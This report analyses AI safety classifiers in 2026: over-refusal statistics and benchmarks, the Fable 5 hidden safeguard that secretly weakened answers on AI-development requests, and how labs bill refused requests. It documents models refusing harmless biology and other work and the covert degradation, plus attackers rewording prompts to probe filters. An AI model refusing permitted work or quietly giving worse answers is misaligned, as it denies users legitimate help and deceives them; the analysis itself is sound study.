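These classifiers screened only for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Fable 5's safeguards, launched on June 9, 2026, covered far more, including biology, hacking, most of chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. Anthropic said at the time that it had tuned them conservatively and that they were stricter than ideal. Andrej Karpathy, who had joined the company the month before, called them "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

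On August 7, Anthropic released a new biology classifier that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, asked internal and outside experts for comments, and retrained the classifier on new examples. Students, clinicians, and patients who want help understanding lab results gained the most. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable "isn't yet usable for professional biology research and drug development".

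The 85% reduction is also an average. If there were 1,000 biology fallbacks a day before the update, there were about 150 afterward. Many of those 150 probably affected professionals whose work the classifier still covered, so a toxicologist, for example, may have noticed no change.

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on September 1, some users could also expect roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Its 85% figure for biology probably describes the August change, not a second cut of the same size. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 confirms that the model still has safeguards on some dual-use biology and cybersecurity tasks, which can serve both good and harmful ends.

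### What system cards measure

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, which reports the lab's tests of the model, gives an over-refusal rate that seems to contradict the launch figures. In a test in seven languages, Fable 5 refused 0.01% of harmless prompts about sensitive subjects through the API and 0.49% in Anthropic's own app. The test covered 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy, so it was much broader than biology. It also counted only prompts that the model declined to engage with. If Fable's safeguards passed a question to Opus 4.8 and Opus answered it, the test presumably recorded no refusal.

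A system prompt can make a model handle more harmful prompts safely, but also refuse more harmless ones. Anthropic tested the API without a system prompt and the app with the one it planned to use at launch. The app refused 48 more of every 10,000 harmless prompts than the API did, and safely handled 157 more of every 10,000 harmful ones. That looks like a good exchange if the two kinds of prompt are equally common. But if harmless questions on these subjects outnumber harmful ones by 100 to 1, the app refuses about 31 more harmless questions for each additional harmful one it handles safely.

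OpenAI's 2026 figures are hard to compare with Anthropic's. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models, and warned of friction for harmless users. The tenfold increase doesn't measure how much of the blocked activity was harmful.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to refuse harmless requests or add judgmental caveats, and that it handled harmful requests more safely. OpenAI tested the model alone, without the classifiers used in the product, on deliberately difficult conversations. The results are good evidence that the model itself improved, but they don't show how often the finished product will block a security researcher's harmless requests.

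OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. This puts more of the burden on a small group and can spare everyone else. If the flags are accurate, this is a clear improvement over treating all users alike, but an honest user flagged by mistake faces a much stricter model than her colleagues do.

### Over-refusal benchmarks

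Researchers began measuring over-refusal systematically in 2023 with XSTest, a set of 250 hand-written safe prompts. It showed that models often refused prompts because of alarming words, regardless of what the sentence meant. OR-Bench later did the same with 80,000 harmless prompts that look toxic. Among the 32 models it tested, those with stronger safety training also tended to refuse more harmless requests.

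*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) ran six models on prompts from ten public test sets, including 5,914 harmless prompts, and found that models now get almost everything right on the classic over-refusal sets. It recorded blocks by the providers' classifiers separately, which is useful because a model can pass XSTest while the filter in front of it blocks a large share of one profession's work.

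Newer and more specialized models also refuse harmless requests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), which tests models that take spoken input, Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) looked at small models that a court or law office could run on its own computers for criminal cases. Statements of legal authority could make these models refuse more, and the paper cites a similar finding in cybersecurity, where saying that the work was authorized increased refusals. A prosecutor who explains why she needs to know how a crime was committed may therefore be refused more often than someone who asks without explaining.

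RefusalBench is the most detailed test of refusals in a single profession. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts. Within each set, the task stayed the same and the target changed. One set asks for a protein that binds to EGFR, an ordinary human protein, then to a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium, then to a bacterial toxin on a US government control list. They ran each prompt five times on each of 19 models in May 2026. They also wrote 15 openly harmful prompts that any model should refuse.

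| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Dual-use prompts refused | Openly harmful prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 32.9% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 17.0% | 96.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.9% | 1.3% |

Grok 4.20 and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused few harmless prompts and nearly all of the openly harmful ones, so a model can refuse openly harmful requests without refusing a large share of ordinary biology questions. Mistral Large 3 hardly ever refused anything, so its users are rarely blocked from harmless work, but other people bear the risk of misuse.

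Weidener and colleagues score each model using Youden's J, which is its refusal rate on dual-use prompts minus its refusal rate on harmless ones. Claude's score fell from 0.67 with Opus 4.5 to 0.23 with Opus 4.7. The newer model refused more than twice as many harmless prompts. Opus 4.5 had already refused every dual-use prompt, so by this measure the additional refusals hindered biologists without improving safety.

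That conclusion has two problems. First, the dual-use prompts describe legitimate research, so it isn't obvious that a model should refuse them, and Gemini gets a poor score partly for helping. Second, a lab may block more ordinary biology because attackers disguise their requests as ordinary biology. Opus 4.7's extra refusals may stop some of these disguised requests, but RefusalBench can't measure this because its prompts contain no jailbreaks.

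The refusals also appear to come from a filter. Of those from Anthropic's models, 99.8% cited safety policy, which Weidener and colleagues interpret as a sign of a few standard templates rather than reasoning about each case. Even among biologists, the burden varied by task. Anthropic's models refused about 10% of harmless prompts on predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those on designing enzymes.

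### How wide to make the safety margin

A simple calculation explains why a careful lab might want a wide safety margin. Let *q* be the probability that a request is malicious, *H* the harm from answering a malicious request, and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking does more good than damage when *qH* is greater than (1 − *q*)*B*, so the lab should block whenever *q* exceeds:

$$q^* = \frac{B}{B + H}$$

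If a wrongful block costs $10 and a malicious request would cause $1,000 of harm, the lab should block any request with more than about a 1% chance of being malicious. If the harm is $1 million, that threshold falls to about one in 100,000, so the lab should block a request that is 99.998% likely to be harmless. This is why the margin can be much wider for biology than for something like phishing emails.

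The best threshold for blocking depends on whose costs the lab counts. Most users won't cancel over one block, so a wrongful block that costs the user $10 might cost the lab only $1 in lost business. A lab that counts only its own $1 will set the threshold about ten times lower and block more requests. It may also count only part of the harm to outsiders, which pushes the threshold back up. The lab's preferred threshold can therefore be too low or too high for everyone else.

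A better classifier narrows the margin without changing any of these values. The threshold stays the same, but fewer harmless requests look suspicious enough to cross it. Improving the classifier mostly requires staff time and delay, and the lab pays for the staff.

### Fable 5's hidden safeguard

Fable 5 launched with one safeguard that users could not see. It applied to requests about frontier AI development, such as building the systems that train large models or designing chips for them. When the safeguard detected such a request, Fable answered less well than it could have, rather than falling back to another model.

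Willison (2026), a software developer and blogger, reproduced the passage of the 319-page system card that disclosed this. The methods included changing the user's prompt, adjusting the model's internal activations, and using small sets of retrained parameters. The safeguard is partly an input defense because it can rewrite the prompt, in this case to make the answer worse. Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organizations. If those organizations used Fable as much as the average customer, the safeguard would have affected about 30% of their requests.

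Anthropic said it worried that Claude could speed up other developers who would build equally dangerous systems without equivalent safeguards, although it was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but it argued that a technical restriction would also hold back the people most willing to break those terms.

Objections came within hours, and Goldman (2026) collected several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, thought the "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that labs use safety as an excuse for monopoly. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its best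 model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic researcher, worried about people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

By June 10, the day after the launch, Anthropic had told Fortune that it would make the safeguard visible, and on June 11 it published a revised system card. Flagged requests would fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice, and the API would return a reason. The company apologized and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff".

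This satisfied the people who objected to the secrecy. It did not address Howard's complaint about who gets to use the model for AI research, and Willison wanted Anthropic to drop the whole category.

Anthropic's explanation describes a real tradeoff between making a safeguard visible and blocking fewer harmless requests. When a safeguard is visible, an attacker can see whether each attempt worked, so he can keep rewording his request and gradually learn what the filter lets through. To allow for this, the lab has to block a wider range of requests than the ones it actually worries about. If the safeguard is hidden, he can't easily tell a deliberately weakened answer from an ordinary mediocre one, so the lab can target a narrower range. Anthropic said it had chosen the hidden version because it could ship quickly "with very few false positives". After the reversal, it warned that users might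 see more of them.

So hiding the safeguard led to fewer but worse mistakes. Suppose the hidden version weakens the answers to 300 harmless requests in a million, and the visible version, with its wider margin, reroutes 900. If each visible fallback takes 15 minutes of the user's time, users lose 225 hours in total. The hidden version wastes less time only if users lose an average of under 45 minutes to each weakened answer, and someone who builds a training system on bad advice could easily lose days.

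The secrecy also harmed people whose requests never triggered the safeguard. Any engineer who got a poor answer about training a model couldn't tell whether Fable's safeguard had degraded it. Anthropic would also have learned of fewer mistakes, since people can't report being wrongly filtered if they don't know it happened.

Hiding the safeguard also probably would not have worked for long against its main targets. A rival AI developer has the skill to run Fable and Opus on the same engineering tasks and compare the results, and would already have known from the system card what to look for.

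### Users who leave without complaining

Critics of strict filters can argue that every published rate understates the damage, because labs can count blocked requests but not the ones people never send. If a thousand biologists each send ten biology questions a week to a model that blocks half of those questions, the lab records 5,000 blocks a week. If 800 of the biologists then give up, the weekly count falls by 80% to 1,000, even though the filter still blocks half the questions it receives.

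People may also leave before they are ever blocked. Loukides, who compiles a monthly list of technology trends for O'Reilly Radar, complains that users can't know in advance what a model will accept, and that the rules can change at any time. A company planning to build a toxicology product could reasonably choose another model for this reason alone, and the first lab's refusal data would not include that lost customer.

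Loukides's own case shows how much disruption a single false positive can cause. He had used Claude every day for a couple of months to read about a dozen news sites and summarize the important articles. Then Sonnet 5's safeguards flagged the task as possible cybersecurity work. The trigger seems to have been the words "vulnerabilities, exploits, threat reporting" in a description of one site, which Claude itself had written. He reworded the description, but the original session kept returning the same error whatever he asked, including when he asked it to save the corrected file to his code repository. A log of blocked requests might show only a handful of errors, but Loukides lost the whole conversation and the time he spent working out what had happened.

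He found substitutes: a smaller Claude model ran the task without trouble, and GPT-5.6 ran a very similar one. That fits the claim that blocks push people toward other models. But he then wrote an article about it, so he didn't leave silently. The protests over the hidden safeguard were also loud, and Anthropic responded within two days. Developers and researchers with an audience seem to make themselves heard easily, but a nursing student who gets a worse answer and closes the app is much less likely to be noticed.

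Some direct evidence on retention comes from Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests among AI models. He told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, in part because of its safeguards. His customers may not be typical, since they have already chosen to use several models, and his business benefits when they switch. Axios presented the looser safeguards in Fable 5.1 as one of several steps to keep customers. This suggests that Anthropic feared losing them, but it doesn't show how many it had lost.

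Published block rates can also exaggerate the harm. If a user has to reword a blocked question four times before it gets through, the answer is delayed by a few minutes, but the lab may count four blocks. Some blocked requests are malicious, and others come from testers trying to break the filter.

The undercounting argument is probably right about specialists, who are blocked often and have good alternatives. It is weaker for the average user, who is rarely blocked. Only a lab could measure how many customers the blocks drive away. Classifiers give each request a score and block those above a threshold, so users whose requests score just above it should closely resemble users whose requests score just below. If the first group cancels more often over the next month, the difference is a fair estimate of the customers lost to blocking. A lab can also search stored conversations for false positives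 that nobody reported. Anthropic gave this as one reason for keeping Fable 5 data for 30 days, which means users give up some privacy for a more accurate filter.

### Releasing early with a wide margin

Anthropic defends its wide margin by saying it avoided weeks or months of delay, and the dates support this. The improved biology classifier arrived 59 days after launch, and Anthropic suspended all access to the model for part of that time.

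Releasing Fable early with a wide margin left almost nobody worse off than delaying it until August would have. During a delay, a biologist would have used Opus 4.8 for all her work that summer. With the early release, she still had to use it for biology but could use Fable for everything else. Most other users got the better model two months sooner.

Anthropic had other options besides delaying the launch. It knew beforehand that the biology classifier was too broad, and it could have put more people on the problem earlier or had verified access for biologists ready on the first day. Either would have taken money or staff time. Anthropic saved those resources by launching with the wide margin, and biologists had harmless requests blocked as a result.

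The argument also doesn't work for people who lose something they already had. Loukides got the same justification in Sonnet 5's error message, which said that broad safeguards let Anthropic "deliver more capabilities faster". But he hadn't asked for more capabilities, and a tool that had worked for him stopped working. Biologists who moved from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 had a similar experience, as refusals of harmless prompts in RefusalBench rose from 33% to 77%. They could stay on the older model while Anthropic offered it, but they would miss the newer model's improvements.

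The argument that blocks are temporary applies only to those that are later lifted. Anthropic still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design after August because it considered them too dangerous to open to everyone, and it planned to give researchers in those fields verified access. Until a drug developer gets that access, her questions go to the weaker model, as they did when Fable 5 launched.

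## Who is billed for a blocked request

A drug developer whose question is refused and sent to a weaker model may also have to pay for the refusal. Blocking a request takes computing power because a classifier, and often the main model too, must process it first. Companies' billing rules show directly how they divide that cost between themselves and the API customers who pay by the token.

### Anthropic's rules in 2026

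Until June 2, 2026, Anthropic charged API customers for a refused request even if the model hadn't produced any output. It then made these early refusals free, according to *Claude Platform* (2026), its list of updates for developers. Fable 5 and its broad biology safeguards came out a week later. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) wrote in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic had changed its billing to keep the cost of fallback low for customers. According to the June version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, early refusals also didn't count toward rate limits, which cap how much a customer can send in a given period.

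On September 24, less than four months after making refusals free, Anthropic started charging again for refusals in three categories, according to its *Claude Platform release notes* (2026): biology, the development of competing AI models, and "reasoning extraction", which means trying to get the model to write out its internal reasoning. Early refusals in cybersecurity and in a catch-all category for other harms are still free.

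The current version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* gives two reasons for the charge. The first is to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around the safeguards. When refusals were free, an attacker could send thousands of rewordings and pay only for the ones that got through. It is unclear whether the charge is large enough to stop this. The second reason is that Anthropic measures few false positives in these three categories. The company seems to want to avoid charging customers for its own mistakes. The timing supports this, since Anthropic didn't charge while its biology classifier was crude and resumed charging seven weeks after releasing a better one.

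Whether customers avoid paying for mistaken blocks depends on what Anthropic counts as a false positive. When a toxicologist's harmless question falls in the safety margin, the classifier blocks it as Anthropic intended, so Anthropic may not count the block as an error, in which case the toxicologist pays for it.

Reasoning extraction raises a similar problem. Many developers ask a model to fill in a "scratchpad" before it answers, or to put its reasoning in a separate field of a data file. Anthropic lists both as common causes of these refusals, and developers can overlook such instructions in a system prompt or tool description. Suppose an app with one of these instructions sends 10,000 requests of 2,000 tokens each to Fable 5, and the classifier blocks them all. At $10 per million input tokens, the developer pays $200 and gets no answers. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this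 category, so the developer has to find the instruction and change it.

Anthropic's help page words the second reason differently, citing the categories with the lowest false positive *rates*. That is a weaker claim than a low number of false positives, because even with a low rate, most of the requests a filter blocks can be harmless if attacks are rare. To judge whether the charge is fair, a customer would want to know what share of the billed refusals were for harmless requests.

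Someone who asks Fable to write malware isn't charged for an early refusal, while a toxicologist is. This can seem backwards, but many people who trigger the cybersecurity classifier are presumably defenders doing ordinary security work, and they would also have to pay if those refusals were billed.

### Answers that stop partway

If a classifier in any category stops an answer after the model has begun writing, Anthropic charges for the input and for the text written so far. Suppose a customer sends Fable 5 a 100,000-token prompt and the cybersecurity classifier stops the answer after 2,000 tokens. The input costs $1.00 and the output, at $50 per million tokens, costs another 10 cents. The customer has no control over when the classifier acts, but would have paid nothing if it had acted before the first word.

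Anthropic tells customers to discard the partial text, but they can sometimes use it if a second model takes over as a fallback. If the app displays text as the model writes it, the second model continues from where the first one stopped. If the app waits for the complete answer, the second model starts over, and the customer pays for text they never see.

### Rate limits, retries and hidden charges

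Since the September change, early refusals have again counted toward rate limits, even when they are free. A security company can therefore use up part of its allowance on requests that produce nothing. Fallback requests count toward the second model's limit. If the customer has reached that limit, the API doesn't attempt the fallback and returns the refusal. A customer who expects many blocked requests has to keep spare capacity on both models.

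Badly written software can make the bill much larger. A refused request is usually refused again if it is resent to the same model, so a program that automatically tries five times can incur charges for five biology refusals. An agent can also split a task among several helper agents, each of which may be refused separately. Because the API reports a refusal as a successful response, a monitoring system that only checks for errors won't detect these refusals.

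Tools that track spending can miss the charges too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) makes Inspect, software for testing AI models. According to AISI's *Fallbacks*, Inspect leaves early refusals out of its cost estimate when a fallback model answers, because it can't determine whether the refusals were in a billed category. A tester who sets a spending limit in Inspect can therefore exceed it without warning.

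### The credit for switching models

Fallback can be expensive in a long conversation because of prompt caching. Normally a model has to read the whole conversation again for every new message. With caching, the lab stores the processed text and charges much less to reuse it, but the customer pays extra to write the text to the cache the first time. Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the write price as 1.25 times the ordinary input price for five minutes of storage and 2 times for an hour. Reading from the cache costs a tenth of the ordinary price on Fable 5 and the Opus models used for fallback.

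Each model has its own cache. When a request moves from Fable to Opus, Opus has nothing stored, and the customer would otherwise have to pay for a new cache. Anthropic gives the customer a credit so that they pay as if the conversation had been on Opus from the start. The credit covers only text already in Fable's cache, not a long document sent for the first time.

Customers who use Anthropic's automatic fallback get the credit without doing anything. Those who write their own software have to claim it under the conditions in Anthropic's *Fallback credit*. The refusal comes with a code that expires after five minutes, and the new request has to match the old one in every part that shapes the prompt. Even a mismatch in certain technical headers can void the claim. Requests sent in bulk for later processing can't use the credit, and refusals by Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheap model for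 high-volume work, don't come with a credit.

For about an hour after a fallback, the API sends later messages in the conversation straight to the model that answered, so customers don't pay for a refusal on every turn. But if a biologist asks one blocked question and then ten harmless ones, Opus may answer all eleven.

### One bill worked through

Suppose a customer sends Fable 5 a 100,000-token prompt, and the model that answers writes 1,000 tokens. Fable 5 costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. By default, blocked cybersecurity requests fall back to Opus 4.8 and blocked biology requests to Opus 5. Each of these models costs $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

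If the prompt is new and the classifier blocks it before any output, the charges are:

- "Cyber" without fallback: nothing.
- "Bio" without fallback: 100,000 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $1.00.
- "Cyber" with fallback: $0.50 for Opus to read the prompt and 2.5 cents for its answer, or $0.525.
- "Bio" with fallback: $1.00 for the refusal and $0.525 for Opus, or $1.525.

An answer from Fable would have cost $1.05. The customer with the cybersecurity question gets the weaker answer for half that, while the customer with the biology question pays 45% more than Fable's answer would have cost.

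The amounts are much smaller if the prompt is already in Fable's cache. The table compares the cases, assuming five-minute caching.

| Case | "Cyber" block | "Bio" block | Fable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, no fallback | $0 | $1.00 | $1.05 |
| New prompt, fallback to Opus | $0.525 | $1.525 | $1.05 |
| Cached prompt, fallback with credit | $0.075 | $0.175 | $0.15 |
| Cached prompt, fallback without credit | $0.65 | $0.75 | $0.15 |

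A developer who doesn't claim the credit loses 57.5 cents on each fallback, compared with 10 cents for a biology refusal when the prompt is cached.

The charge also affects whether a biologist should try Fable at all. She could send her new prompt straight to Opus for $0.525. If a share *p* of her prompts draws a billed refusal and then falls back, the extra cost of each answer she does get from Fable is:

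$$0.525 + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

When refusals were free, a Fable answer cost her 52.5 cents more than an Opus answer, no matter how often Fable blocked her. When refusals are charged, the extra cost is still 52.5 cents if Fable blocks none of her prompts, but it rises to $1.525 if Fable blocks half of them and $9.525 if it blocks nine in ten. Charging for refusals therefore gives the people Fable blocks most a reason to stop trying the better model, even though it would have answered some of their questions.

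### Amazon's filter charge

Amazon sells filters as a separate product called Guardrails, which developers can add to models on its Bedrock service. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, if the filter blocks a request, the developer pays for the filter but not for the model. If the request passes, the developer pays for the model and for checks on both the request and the answer, even if the filter blocks the answer.

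At the $0.15 per 1,000 text units that Amazon announced in 2024, running one content filter on a 100,000-token prompt costs about 6 cents, assuming four characters per token. A request blocked before it reaches the model costs only that amount. If the model charges the same as Opus 5, a request that produces a 1,000-token answer costs about 59 cents in total, whether the answer is delivered or blocked.

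Developers who use Amazon's filters pay for every check, including the great majority that find nothing wrong. Anthropic bills a request that passes its classifiers at the model's ordinary rates, so any screening cost it recovers from customers is included in the price of tokens. Amazon's customers can see what the filters cost and save money by removing them. Because they choose the filters, they have some control over the mistakes they pay for. Anthropic's customers can't adjust its biology classifier to suit their work.

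Anthropic's refusal charges apply to Claude models on every platform, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so a developer can encounter both systems. If her own filter on Bedrock blocks a biology question, she pays only for the filter, but if the question passes the filter and Anthropic's classifier blocks it, she pays for the refusal as well.

### SpaceXSI's flat fee

SpaceXSI, which sells the Grok models, charges a flat fee of 5 cents for each request that its system catches breaking the usage rules before the model generates anything, according to its *Pricing*. The fee applies in its Responses API, one of the ways for software to call Grok. If the model has already generated an answer, the customer pays for that answer.

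The fee is 5 cents, whether the prompt is a short question or a long report. Grok 4.7 input costs $2 per million tokens, so processing a 250-token question normally costs 0.05 cents, and the fee is 100 times that. Processing a 100,000-token prompt normally costs 20 cents, and the fee is a quarter of that.

Anthropic's charge rises with prompt length. A billed refusal on Fable 5 costs less than 5 cents if the prompt is under 5,000 tokens and more if it is longer. A chat app with short questions would therefore lose more per mistake under SpaceXSI's rule, while a company that analyzes long scientific papers would lose more under Anthropic's.

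SpaceXSI's fee also has no published exception for categories where the filter makes many mistakes. If it wrongly flags 500 of a customer's requests, the customer owes $25. That is a small amount for most businesses, but an honest customer pays the same fee per flagged request as an attacker.

### OpenAI and Microsoft

OpenAI's Moderation API, which developers can use to check text for unsafe content, is free, according to OpenAI's *Safety best practices*. OpenAI therefore pays for the computing, at least at first, and developers pay only to connect their software to it.

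OpenAI also runs checks on biology and cybersecurity requests, which can delay or withhold an answer. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* doesn't mention charges. It suggests rewriting the request with a narrower scope. Customers with repeated false positives can contact support with the exact message, the model, the time, the request ID and a description of the task with anything sensitive removed. This takes staff time, whether or not the customer is billed for the request.

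Customers have complained on OpenAI's forum about paying for blocked requests. In *Openai keeps billing me for failed requests*, a thread from 2024, a developer reported a charge of over $100 for batches that failed within seconds because a filter had flagged the prompts. In *Credits charged for pre-compute moderation blocks?*, a user objected to paying the full price of a video when the filter had rejected the prompt immediately, but was more willing to accept a charge when OpenAI had already generated most of the video. These are individual complaints and don't establish what OpenAI charges now, but they explain why the timing of a block matters to customers.

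Microsoft's Azure cloud also checks requests to OpenAI models before the model answers. A support moderator explained this to Rota (2026), in *Azure OpenAI content filter 400 errors*, after Azure blocked requests that Rota considered safe. Unlike Claude's refusals, these blocks return an error, so ordinary error monitoring can catch them. The moderator did not say whether the customer pays for a blocked request.

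### From the bill to the incidence

The company that receives a bill can often pass some of it on. The simplest case is a cost that applies to every unit sold, such as the computing for a classifier that reads all requests. In a competitive market, the share that buyers bear is:

$$\frac{\varepsilon_S}{\varepsilon_S + |\varepsilon_D|}$$

This is Benzarti's formula rearranged to give the buyers' share, where ε_S and ε_D are again the elasticities of supply and demand. The vertical bars remove the minus sign from ε_D, which is negative because people buy less when the price rises.

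Suppose a million tokens cost $10 and every lab starts screening inputs, which costs 10 cents per million tokens. If a 1% rise in price would make labs offer 4% more tokens and customers buy 1% fewer, customers bear 4 / (4 + 1), or 80%, of the screening cost. They pay 8 cents more per million tokens, and labs keep 2 cents less after paying for screening.

Customers pay 0.8% more and buy 0.8% less. The price labs keep falls by 0.2%, and with a supply elasticity of 4 they also offer 0.8% less, so the market balances. If customers paid the full 10 cents, they would buy 1% less while labs would want to sell as much as before, so labs would have to cut their prices to sell the rest.

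How buyers and labs split the cost can change over time. When chips are scarce and data centers are full, labs can't add much capacity at any price. If the elasticity of supply is only 0.5, buyers bear a third of the cost and labs bear two thirds. Once labs can build more data centers, supply becomes more elastic and buyers bear more of the cost.

API customers can pass part of their share on to their own users. If a study app's maker passes half of the 8-cent increase on to students, the students pay 4 cents of the original 10, the app maker pays 4 and the lab pays 2. The maker of an app with a flat monthly subscription may absorb its whole share until it next changes its prices.

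The formula doesn't cover fixed costs, such as the prizes Anthropic paid for finding jailbreaks. These don't make the next million tokens more expensive to supply, so they give a lab no immediate reason to raise its price. They can still affect prices later if they keep small companies out of the market.

### What the billing rule still decides

Anthropic's refusal charges can matter even if the split between buyers and sellers is the same whichever side formally pays, as in the textbook model. That model covers only buyers and sellers of the same thing, and a refusal charge also moves costs from one group of buyers to another.

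If a lab gets a million requests that each cost 1 cent to read, and it refuses 500 of them, it spends $5 reading requests it refuses. It could charge the blocked customers that $5, or it could make refusals free and recover the money by adding 0.05% to the price of reading everyone else's requests. Free refusals therefore work like insurance, since everyone pays a tiny premium and the people who get blocked don't receive a separate bill.

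The example also suggests that recovering costs is a weak reason to charge for blocked requests, which may be why Anthropic doesn't give it. But if blocked requests are free, attackers have less reason to hold back, and, as with insurance, other customers pay for the computing power the attackers' requests use.

Charging for blocked requests also removes one reason for the lab to fix its filter. When refusals are free, the lab loses money on each wrongful block because it processes the request without getting paid. When it charges, it earns the input price for an answer it didn't deliver, though lost customers could easily outweigh that income. Anthropic limits this problem by charging only where it measures few false positives, and it has said that the list of billed categories may change as it keeps measuring.

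API customers can also check requests before sending them. Reading a 100,000-token prompt with the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model costs about $0.0075 at OpenRouter's price, compared with $1.00 for a biology refusal on Fable 5. If the smaller model could predict Fable's refusals perfectly, using it would save money for any app with more than about one billed refusal per 130 prompts. In practice, it would miss some refusals and stop some prompts that Fable would have accepted. The same text would also go through two sets of filters, and the API customer would pay for the first.

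Some of the tax studies that Benzarti reviews suggest that people may react less to a charge they don't notice. Refusal charges are easy to miss because they appear as token counts in a response marked as successful. A customer who doesn't see them won't switch to another lab because of them, so she probably bears more of the cost than the formula predicts.

### Market power and open-weight rivals

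Only a few companies sell the most capable models, so the formula for competitive markets may not fit. A lab with market power can set its price above cost, and how much of a new cost it passes on to customers depends on the shape of the demand curve.

Suppose demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, and nobody would pay more than $30 per million tokens. A single seller with costs of $6 per million makes the most profit by charging $18, halfway between the two. If screening adds 10 cents to its costs, the best price becomes $18.05. Customers pay half of the increase, whereas in a competitive market where supply could expand at constant cost, they would pay all of it.

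Other patterns of demand give the opposite result. If a 1% price rise cuts sales by 3% at any price, the seller does best by charging one and a half times its costs. A defense that adds 10 cents to costs then raises the price by 15 cents, so customers pay more than the defense costs. We therefore can't tell from market power alone whether customers or shareholders pay.

How much of a cost is passed on to customers also depends on how many competitors face it. In a standard model with four equal firms and straight-line demand, a 10-cent cost that all four face raises the market price by 8 cents. If only one of them faces it, the price rises by 2 cents, and that firm absorbs most of the cost and loses sales to the others.

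Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, push the market toward this second case. A company that hosts one doesn't have to run the classifiers that Anthropic or OpenAI runs, so a lab that raises its price to pay for screening can lose customers to hosts that screen less. In the earlier competitive example, if rivals made customers four times as sensitive to price, the buyers' share would fall from 80% to 50%. The lab would bear more of the cost and have more reason to look for cheaper or weaker defenses.

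Current prices suggest that this pressure is limited at the top of the market. Grok 4.7 costs $2 per million input tokens and Fable 5.2 costs $8. Few customers would pay four times as much if they saw the two as interchangeable. A lab with a clearly better model can probably add a few cents for screening without losing many of the customers who need that model. It has less room to raise prices for everyday work, which cheap models do well enough.

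Price changes in 2026 don't show how much of the screening cost customers pay. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices 20% below those of Fable 5.1, and the model came out less than seven weeks after refusal charges returned. The new model may be cheaper to run, and competitors may have forced the cut, so the lower prices don't show that Anthropic absorbed the cost of its safeguards.

The September billing change would be a better test. It raised costs for apps with many biology refusals but not for those with many cybersecurity refusals. A researcher with access to the data could compare how the two groups changed their subscription prices and their use of Fable afterward. If the biology apps raised prices by more, their users paid part of the charge. If they kept prices the same but sent more requests straight to Opus, their users may have gotten weaker answers instead of higher prices.

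## Duties placed on business customers and verified users

A lab can also pass on costs by giving customers some of the safety work. Unlike charges for refused requests, the hours a developer spends tracking suspicious users or a security researcher spends collecting certificates do not appear on a bill.

### Suspending a company for one user's requests

OpenAI lets API customers send a code, called a safety identifier, for each end user, but doesn't require it. The customer makes the code by hashing the user's email address or username, which means running it through a formula that is hard to reverse. For users who haven't logged in, the customer can send a session code instead.

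According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company uses automated systems to monitor traffic to models it rates as High or Critical for hacking ability. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI can issue warnings and, after human review, temporarily suspend the customer's whole organization. If the customer sends user identifiers, OpenAI can follow the same steps but suspend only the user concerned. A customer who thinks OpenAI made a mistake can wait out the seven-day suspension or ask support to end it early. OpenAI acknowledges that it is still calibrating these checks and may flag legitimate security research.

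The biology and chemistry checks are harsher on the individual, because OpenAI can't currently unblock an identifier. OpenAI also expects the customer to stop a blocked person from opening a new account, and the whole organization can still lose access after repeated violations. A bank can probably recognize a blocked person who returns, but a free app that asks only for an email address can't.

Suppose an app has 20,000 users, and each has a one-in-a-million chance per week of triggering a seven-day suspension. The app can expect about one suspension a year. If requests don't identify individual users, the whole app is suspended and its users lose a combined 140,000 days of access, rather than the seven days lost when only one person is suspended. If the app earns $50,000 a week and refunds everyone, the developer should be willing to pay up to about $52,000 a year to avoid the problem,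 and adding a user identifier to each request costs far less than that.

The threat of a group penalty pushes the developer to use information that OpenAI lacks. The developer may know a user's name, payment history and employer, and can limit new accounts or run its own filter. Blocklists put similar pressure on internet providers to police spammers. But honest users also have to go through the extra checks, and they lose service in a suspension they did nothing to cause.

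Identifiers also weaken this pressure, because once a developer sends them, one user's misuse may cost it only a $20 subscription. Its main remaining reason to police users is the threat to the whole organization after repeated violations, and it is unclear how many violations count as "repeated".

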